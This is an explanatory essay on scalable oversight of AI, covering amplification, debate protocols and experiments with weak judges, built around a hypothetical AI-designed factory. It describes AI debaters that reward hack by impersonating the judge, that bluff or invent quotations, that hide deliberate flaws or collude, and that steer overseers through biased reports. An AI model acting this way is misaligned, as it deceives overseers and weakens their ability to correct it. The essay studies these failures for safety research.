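In 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of amplification, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky's first objection was that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. Many kind, honest people who each follow simple rules for writing symbols on paper could together be running a computer program that none of them understands. If the program were planning something terrible, their kindness wouldn't help because they couldn't see the plan.

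Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole. He argued that harmful aims come from specific pressures, such as searching hard for whatever earns approval. He hoped to start with weak assistants free of such pressures, combine them without introducing new pressures, and repeat the process.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people who each worked for one day could produce advanced ideas. His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires calculus. He asked who would invent it if everyone started out knowing only arithmetic and could learn some algebra by evening. Christiano thought that people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each had little time. He saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be split up, and hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions.

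The objection most relevant to the factory was that an AI's work could include hidden functions. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it also uses the computer's memory chips to send radio signals. The operators could likewise confirm that a part does its job without knowing whether it does anything else. Christiano's answer was to have a more capable overseer, made up of a person and AI assistants, examine the internal reasoning of the AI that did the work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which this team inspects each new model as it trains. Christiano also wanted ways to find the situations where a model was most likely to behave badly. He said that if either kind of check proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

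Yudkowsky thought an AI that could imitate a person closely enough to preserve their good intentions would already be dangerously capable. Christiano hoped instead for imitations that made many mistakes but never worked toward harmful ends. In a related discussion, he added that the AI in training would always be only slightly more capable than the best system people already trusted. Buck Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would consider even the first AI in this series unsafe, since any learning process powerful enough to produce a useful assistant might also give it hidden aims.

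They both thought a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and Christiano thought even a tenfold one would be almost hopeless. The threefold overhead of voting in the earlier example would fit within that limit, but the overhead of reviewing every pair of parts might not.

Yudkowsky remained interested in the idea but didn't think it worked as it stood, and Christiano accepted that most of the difficulties were real. The Towers of Hanoi result supports Christiano on one point, since a million tiny contributions together completed a task that a single model could not do reliably. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about invention, because the experimenters supplied the strategy.

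### Building the design from small tasks

Christiano expects the design work itself to happen in pieces, whereas the operators so far have been trying to split up a finished design. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he predicts that early powerful AI systems will learn on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects. Many people would take part at first, and fewer as automation increased. He says Yudkowsky ignores this kind of system when he makes his point about the consequences of a million failed attempts at nanotechnology. Developers could let an AI fail a million times at predicting whether a joint will hold, which is much cheaper and safer than a million failed factories.

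If he is right, the operators would receive, along with several megabytes of instructions, a record of which assistant did each job, what it had to work with and how well it had done on similar jobs. That would make honest mistakes easier to trace, and each assistant would have fewer opportunities to hide something that depended on the whole design.

Some AI agents already work partly this way. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that splits a long everyday request into an ordered list of smaller jobs and merges the results at the end. To save space, the system passes on each job's results but not the full record of how it produced them. That is sensible for everyday requests, but the factory's operators would need to keep the full record.

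Developers can also reward an AI for each good step instead of waiting for the final result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has an answer that someone can check on its own. Much of AI agents' work has no such answers. In the factory project, a calculation of how much a joint will bend could be scored reliably within minutes, but the decision to use that kind of joint might look sensible for months, until someone discovered how the joint behaved with the rest of the design.

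Quick feedback also covers only what the small tasks measure. An AI could learn to make strong joints and to control heat from thousands of separate tests on each. But unless someone thought to test hot joints, they might not be tested until the factory started running.

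## Could a debate between AIs expose a flaw that no human would find?

The operators have trouble checking the factory's design even in small pieces, partly because they don't know which pieces to worry about. A second AI about as capable as the designer might know. The operators could reward it for finding fault with the design, let the designer answer, and then judge only the point on which the two still disagree.

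*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the theory of AI debate, illustrates the need for such debates with the story of Robert Moses. Moses never held elected office in New York, but he drafted state laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. The post's solution is to have an equally skilled opponent of Moses take part in the drafting.

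In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs to debate each other. Two AIs receive a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which the judge can check. The debate is much shorter than a full comparison of the two places because each AI follows only the line of argument it thinks is strongest. Similarly, a dispute about whether the factory overheats might come down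 to how well one alloy conducts heat, which a laboratory can measure.

The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. Theory can show what conditions the debaters and the argument would have to meet for honesty to win.

### What perfect debaters could prove

The original theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One example is working out who wins from a given position in Go, if the rules limit the number of moves. A program can explore one line of play, erase it and reuse the memory for the next, but it may have to explore an enormous number of lines.

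A judge who can do only quick calculations can't solve such problems alone. If an AI offers a solution that is easy to check, such as a completed sudoku, the judge can settle somewhat harder questions. Each further round of reply and counter-reply extends the range of questions the judge can settle. With perfect play and enough rounds, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

In a debate, the *defender* is the AI that makes a claim, and the *critic* is the AI that attacks it. For example, the defender might say there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498.

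1. The defender has to say how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. The true numbers are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of its answers must be wrong.
2. The critic points to a wrong answer, and the defender splits that range in half again.
3. After about 20 splits, the two disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge checks it.

The judge has done some addition and one simple test. The same method works for a simulation with no randomness. If two AIs disagreed about the 10¹⁵-step simulation of the factory, they could take about 50 rounds to narrow the dispute to one step. The judge would still have to trust the physics in the simulation.

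The critic's job is much harder than the judge's, because the critic must identify which half of the range the defender miscounted. The theorem assumes that both debaters can do unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### When both debaters know that something is wrong

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions under rules like these, a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*. Such an argument contains an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can find with reasonable effort.

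Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. At the time, nobody could find those primes. A dishonest defender says that the number is prime. To support this, it picks some number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The critic can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so it knows one of these statements is false. But if it could reliably tell which, it could find the factors by repeating the process.

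A judge could probably see through this trick, because factoring is known to be hard, so the defender's failure to find factors means little. The physics arguments were harder to see through. To build one, a debater repeatedly picks a supporting statement that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It ends up either defending something true or with enough false statements to support a wrong answer easily. It doesn't need to know which statements are false, and its opponent may not know either.

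Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 statements. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. Whether the argument is honest or not, the judge hears one debater say there is probably a mistake somewhere and the other say there probably isn't.

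They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single error by searching, or robust enough that only many errors could make it fail. They thought many important decisions would fit neither description.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the defender write out every step. Each step is simple enough to judge separately, so the critic can go through them in order until it finds the mistake. The critic names the step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one.

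This fixes the main weakness of the 2018 theorem. An honest debater needs to do only slightly more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When people's judgments are consistent, the number of those judgments the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

The protocol also allows for judgments that vary from person to person. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, the defender might exclude a study and predict that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with the prediction.

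In this version, the judge needs a number of samples proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how far the conclusion could move if every human judgment shifted slightly. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 takes about 20 million samples. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, but *K* itself can be as large as the number of steps in the argument, in which case the method saves the judge no work.

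The larger limitation is that the defender has to write the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach its answer in a short series of steps that people can't follow, while the version they could follow is too long to write. If the length of that version grew with the square of the number of steps, a million steps of AI reasoning would become a trillion.

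If the debaters wrote out only the step they disagree about, the critic would have to find the faulty step in the AI's own short version. Both AIs may be unable to identify that step, so obfuscated arguments would become possible again.

The post suggests letting the critic challenge the defender with related problems that the critic built and can therefore solve. In the RSA example, the critic could multiply two large primes it chose and ask the defender to factor the product. If the defender fails, we learn little from its report that it found no factors of RSA-2048. Similarly, the factory's critic could plant faults in copies of the design and check whether the designer's inspection methods find them. The idea works in only some of the post's examples.

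### A critic that only gives probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the critic find the error. The defender splits its claim into sub-claims, and the critic estimates the probability that each is true. The defender must then choose a sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim.

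Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The critic gives each a 99% chance of being true. The defender picks one, which is almost certainly true, so the critic's estimate was off by only one percentage point. If the defender hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the critic's estimate there is off by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The defender scores more when the critic's estimates are further off, so it gains almost nothing from hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

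The same tactic can defeat some honest defenders. If a true conclusion depends on all 100 of its sub-claims, a critic that gives each one a 99% chance makes the conclusion look only about 37% likely (0.99¹⁰⁰, if errors are independent). Each number is so nearly right that the defender gains little by challenging it. An honest defender can therefore count on winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't become much more or less likely when the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly. In a dispute about software, the defender would need enough overlapping tests that the conclusion didn't depend on any single one.

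If a true argument is unstable, the procedure rejects it, which for the factory is the safer kind of error.

The protocol has other limits:

- The honest defender must be able to answer every sub-claim that might come up.
- The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.
- The critic's best strategy depends on the defender's, and the bound on the critic's work includes a factor of 2³*q* in the exponent sense, 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step. With ten sub-claims, that factor is already about a billion.

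Three of the authors also found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. The current paper suggests that debaters provide Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims, where the whole argument can depend on one step, and use debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

### How much depends on each sub-claim

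*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler procedure for the same class of arguments and works out the resources it requires. The defender splits its claim into sub-claims and answers each one. If the critic can show that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-claim at random, and the defender must split it in turn. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the sub-claim that remains.

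In their main example, people would accept a claim if a majority of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. Say there are 300 papers and the defender claims that 200 qualify. If there is no majority, at most 150 qualify, so the defender must be wrong about at least 50 of its 200. A critic that picks one of the 200 at random has at least a 50/200 = 1/4 chance of catching one that doesn't qualify. Ten independent picks would raise that chance to about 94%.

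Now suppose the defender claims a bare majority, 50 papers out of 99. One bad paper would overturn the conclusion, and it could be any of the 50, so the critic has to check them all to be sure that none is bad.

The difference between these cases is their *sensitivity*, ρ, which measures how easily errors in a few sub-claims can overturn a conclusion. To calculate it, give each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. Sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. With 200 papers out of 300, it takes 50 errors to lose the majority, so each of the 200 gets a weight of 1/50 and

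ρ = 200 × 1/50 = 4

With 50 out of 99, a single error is enough, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ = 50. If the critic picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

When the argument has several levels, the critic has to pick a false sub-claim at each. With *d* levels, its chance of catching a lie is at least

1/ρ*ᵈ*

so it takes on the order of ρ*ᵈ* debates to catch a lie reliably. With 300 sub-claims at each of three levels and a sensitivity of 4, one debate catches a lie at least once in 64 tries, and about 290 debates catch it 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 27 million sub-claims.

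The critic only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false. Unlike the earlier protocol, this one gives a guarantee for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. An honest defender always wins if it can find a low-sensitivity way to split its claim into sub-claims and can answer all of them.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can do much better if the only way to use human judgment is to ask people questions. Suppose that an argument has sensitivity of at least ρ at every level and that all the questions at the bottom are different. Any procedure whose chance of error is at most ε then needs at least

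(1 − 2ε)ρ*ᵈ*

human judgments. This is true even if the critic is honest and can see the entire argument.

### One bad part among 10,000

The result's definition of sensitivity suggests what would happen in this factory, although the result doesn't mention factories. The designer might claim that all *q* parts are safe. A single unsafe part makes the claim false, so each part needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is *q*. If one of 10,000 parts has a hidden flaw, checking one part at random finds it with probability 1/10,000.

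Grouping the parts doesn't help. If the designer divides them into 100 assemblies of 100 parts, the sensitivity falls to 100, but the argument now has two levels, and 100² is again 10,000. Finding one hidden flaw this way takes about as much work as checking every part, and even that doesn't cover the ways the parts might affect one another.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) finds a similar figure for a person reviewing a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements, one random check exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/*J*. The paper also allows for mistakes by the reviewer, so each extra check makes it harder for a bad schedule to pass but gives a good one another chance to fail. With thousands of parts to check, some false alarms would be almost certain, so the factory's reviewers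 couldn't reject the design at the first one.

A good critic might avoid most of this work. The lower bound limits only what anyone can learn by asking people questions, so a critic can still work things out from its own knowledge of chemistry. If the critic can see that one joint is dangerous, the judge only has to examine that joint.

Whether a critic would find a flaw depends partly on how the flaw got there. Both AIs may miss an honest mistake. If the designer hid the flaw on purpose, at least one AI knows where it is, which gives some hope that an equally capable critic could find it. But hiding something can be much easier than finding it. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result, while an opponent with the same abilities may have no practical way to recover them. A copy of the designer might recognize its tricks better than another AI would,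 although the operators would then have to worry about the two colluding.

Li and colleagues mention two possible ways around their bound. One is to use the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the defender. The other is to drop the assumption that people can only answer questions. Computer scientists have much more powerful methods for checking a computation, but these require reading the program behind it, which nobody can do for human judgment.

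### Would a fault-tolerant design help?

Engineers often build machines that keep working when some parts fail. The operators could ask for a factory that stays safe despite a few flaws, which would change the claim that the debaters must settle. The table compares three designs, with sensitivities calculated from Li and colleagues' definition.

| Design | Errors needed to make it unsafe | Sensitivity | Chance that one random check finds an error |
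|---|---|---|---|
| Any flaw among 10,000 parts is dangerous | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Each of 1,000 sections has three shut-offs, and any one of them can stop it | 3 in the same section | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The factory stays safe unless at least 500 of its 10,000 parts have flaws | 500 | 20 | 5% |

The extra shut-offs help less than one might expect because a dishonest designer needs to disable only three of the 3,000, as long as they are in the same section, and a random check will usually miss them. The third design is much easier to check because, if it is unsafe, 90 random checks will find a flawed part about 99% of the time.

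This protection also works against deliberate flaws, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the defender lies. A designer that knows the critic will pick parts at random can't gain by choosing where to put the flaws. It still has to put them in at least 500 parts, which makes them easy to find.

But the procedure assumes that the factory can tolerate 499 flawed parts, wherever they are and whatever is wrong with them, and it requires people to be able to confirm this. A dishonest designer would do better to make that assumption false than to sabotage individual parts. For example, every part might pass inspection while a single line in the shared control instructions switched off all the safety systems at once. The parts might also share an unsafe material. Every review could then be wrong for the same reason, a problem that Bowkis and colleagues see in debate as well as in split reviews.

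A single part could also cause some harms alone. If one manipulator could start copying itself, having 9,999 sound ones wouldn't prevent it. Fault tolerance would help most with functions that many parts can share, such as cooling or shutting down. The operators would still need another safety argument for anything one part could do alone.

### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

Most of this theory treats the judge's answer to the final question as correct, or at least correct on average. The 2023 protocol can handle judgments that vary, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some questions. Asking more people doesn't help if they share a misconception. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human biases can cause such systematic errors.

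Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes requiring that the whole procedure stay safe despite both random and systematic errors in the human judge's answers. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide how much error to allow for.

The question is hard because the errors won't be spread evenly. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of questions on the factory's chemistry. That might be tolerable if questions came up at random, but a debater that knew which questions people get wrong could steer the debate toward them. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem even without dishonesty, because training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch.

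Mistaken verdicts do further damage if developers use the debates for training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier theorists mostly studied whether a judge could recognize a correct answer, and largely ignored whether the AIs would learn to give one. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions, and after each debate they are told the judge's verdict but never the true answer.

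Let *d* now be the number of mistakes that even the best learner might make if the judge were always right. For every *d*, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem in which *k* wrong verdicts can force any learner to make on the order of *dk* mistakes. They also describe a learner that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average, so the estimate is right to within a constant factor.

Ordinary learning from examples leads to far fewer mistakes, roughly *k* + √(*dk*) + *d* for a problem of similar difficulty. With *d* = 20 and *k* = 50, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 mistakes, compared with 1,000 in the debate. Other problems may be easier than the constructed ones. Still, if the operators trained the designer on debates and misjudged 50 of them, they couldn't assume that it had learned only 50 wrong lessons.

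The same paper finds that the number of wrong answers depends on how developers score the critic. An honest defender with a sound argument wins however hard the critic tries. So in the worst case the critic loses every debate, whatever strategy it uses, and a critic scored only on this worst case has no reason to look for lies. In one example, a poor strategy that this scoring permits leaves at least a quarter of the answers wrong on average. If the scoring instead ignores debates that the critic could not have won, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many questions there are.

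In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even with this better scoring, while debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Developers could use the cooperative approach only if they trusted both AIs to work together to find the truth.

Lechner and colleagues also think that the advantage that makes a very capable AI hard to supervise is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't than from doing more computation than its judge, as most debate theory assumes. Their example is AlphaFold, which probably succeeds by having learned what the proteins found in nature are like.

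If so, debate may reveal less of what the designer knows. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from generalizing over data, and say debate deals with the first. The designer might believe that an alloy will stay strong because it resembles thousands of others in ways it can't put into words. The critic might have the opposite impression for reasons it can't explain either. The operators would learn more from testing the alloy than from the debate, however long it ran.

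### Winning honestly and still steering the judge

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can influence the operators in ways they didn't ask for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe is right and wins. But it can choose evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause and the judge never examined it.

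They study this in the 2023 protocol, where the defender reports a probability at each step. The defender adds a small bias, Δ, to each report, upward or downward depending on the hidden message. A small enough bias hardly affects the defender's chance of winning. The amount of information conveyed over *T* steps depends on Δ²*T*, so a bias ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many steps to convey the same amount.

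As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic object to a pattern as well as to a single report. The judge averages the errors over the last *N* steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average, leaving the steady bias, so a window of 100 steps can reveal a bias about ten times smaller than a single step can. The check requires more work from the judge and catches only a bias that stays in the same direction.

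For the factory, corrigibility is a concern as well as accuracy. A designer could truthfully convince the operators that the factory is safe, and choose its evidence to convince them that staged trials are a waste of time too. Even if it won the debate fairly, it would have manipulated the people who were supposed to be able to correct it.

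## What have experiments with weak judges and stronger models found?

The proofs about debate assume capable debaters and a judge who gets the last small question right. Only experiments can show whether real judges do better with a debate than without one. The most relevant experiment would have people judge a design far beyond their understanding, but the factory's operators can't run it because nobody would know whether the verdict was correct.

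Researchers therefore study a smaller version of the problem. They choose questions whose answers they know, have strong AIs argue about them, and count how often a weaker judge is right. They can make the judge weaker by hiding information from it. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes experiments in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not, though the debaters can show the judge verified quotations. Researchers can also use a less capable AI instead of a person as the judge.

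Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. Michael treats consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback. In the standard version, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for the answer it chose itself. If it chooses correctly 74% of the time, that judge scores 74%. Debate can therefore look much better or worse depending on which version it is compared with.

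### The first experiments, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about such stories did not significantly help people answer questions. A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges in that study made many of their errors under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters further improved judges' accuracy.

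In all of these successes, the judge had not read the story, so some of the benefit probably came from the debaters finding the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried mathematics, programming and logic problems, which the judge could see in full. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these problems, and it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. The factory's operators are closer to this second situation, since they have all the files but can't understand them.

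### Training an AI against a judge it can outgrow

The strongest evidence for debate so far comes from using it in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as the judge. The model in training, Alice, writes a solution. The judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct, and her reward, *r*, is the share of votes in her favor. In the debate version, a second copy of the model, Bob, criticizes the solution before the vote and receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The judge was not trained, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

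Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to reward hack, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions did this. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed

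(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The lack of a later decline matters more than the two extra points. Developers who don't know the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

The result depended on strict limits on the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials his critiques kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge was biased toward long answers. The researchers then penalized critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will usually teach the critic to exploit the judge. But the limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error, and explaining a flaw in a molecular factory might easily take more than 150 words.

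The instructions given to Bob had little lasting effect. One version told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because he got no reward for conceding.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. When Alice had no opponent, she exploited this judge faster than the normal one. Letting her answer Bob's critique brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But Bob often bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem.

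In a test of *prompted misalignment*, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to about the usual peak. The researchers think this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a relatively mild test because an instruction in a prompt differs from an aim the model has learned. When they also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, because the judge kept believing him and he won debates that way.

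In another experiment, the researchers trained Bob with the help of true answers and rewarded him in two ways. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but he improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the truth. A critic could likewise know that the factory was dangerous and still fail to persuade the operators.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026. Debate training made the solutions more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a version with more turns, it would first say that the solution looked correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the other AI could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

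Wells and colleagues used easier problems than the other experiment did, and their model had nearly mastered them at the start. They also restricted how long the model could reason, and they set no comparable word limit to keep their critic from overwhelming the judge. Neither group has shown which difference mattered most.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same problem without training a model. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side used its most successful attempts. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop. Choosing the strongest critiques did not clearly help further, though the main experiments covered only 28 questions and could have missed a small benefit.

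This seems to conflict with the Google experiments, in which a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. A likely reason is that choosing among 50 attempts can only select tricks the model already uses sometimes, whereas training can develop new ones. An untrained critic may be good enough against the existing tricks but not against new ones.

Kenton and colleagues also found that when they trained on a fifth of their problems, Alice's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than her skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each type of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, an AI that learned to fool its graders on easy tasks might fool them on the factory too, even if its engineering skill did not carry over as well.

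### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without any training. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of that model acts as critic and decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model from the same family then judges the solution. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

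They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two groups,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and recall is the share of that group that it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never catches a wrong solution.

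Debate helped three of the five pairs of models:

| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
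| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters more to the factory's operators.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate succeeded only when the critic was better at recognizing correct solutions than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. The judges in those pairs also checked solutions themselves less often when a critic was present. They had done so in 61% to 82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 53% with one. Because both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairs, the results can't show whether each matters separately.

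An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics and reports that debate improved on consultancy in five of eight settings. How much debate appears to help depends on the comparison. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution, without any arguments. Debate there mainly avoided the harm that consultancy did. The gains on the logic puzzles are more convincing because debate beat both alternatives by a wide margin.

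The update also suggests that even the better judges often followed the critic instead of checking it. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. But the researchers think that much of the benefit came from judges simply agreeing with a better critic.

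A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 might favor debate, because it gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points in the three original successes. His second objection, which is harder to answer, was that a critic that is free to agree is not really an opponent, so the experiment may show only that a second opinion helps. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial, and plan to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debates under training.

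In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with or without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. The proofs about debate rely on many rounds that narrow a dispute to one small point, so an experiment in which the verdict rarely changes after the first critique is weak evidence about that process.

### People as judges

Most of these studies use an AI in place of a human judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both human and AI judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

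The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. Among judges who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

This is encouraging because debate corrected more people than it misled, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. Each group had only around 80 or 90 people, so chance could account for the nine-point difference between their final scores.

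When the researchers combined people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, although only about a quarter of the judgments met that standard. The operators could therefore treat an unsure verdict as a refusal.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges differed from people partly because models that already know most of the answers have little room to improve. The researchers tried to offset this by instructing some models to hold a false belief. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before a debate to 8.1% after it. The model may have been obeying the instruction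 rather than weighing the arguments.

Discussion made panels of AI judges more reliable only when the judges were different models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of three different models, they switched 18.7% of the time when they were right and 25.8% when they were wrong. Operators who want a panel of AI judges for the factory should therefore avoid filling it with copies of one model.

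### Advisers who try to agree

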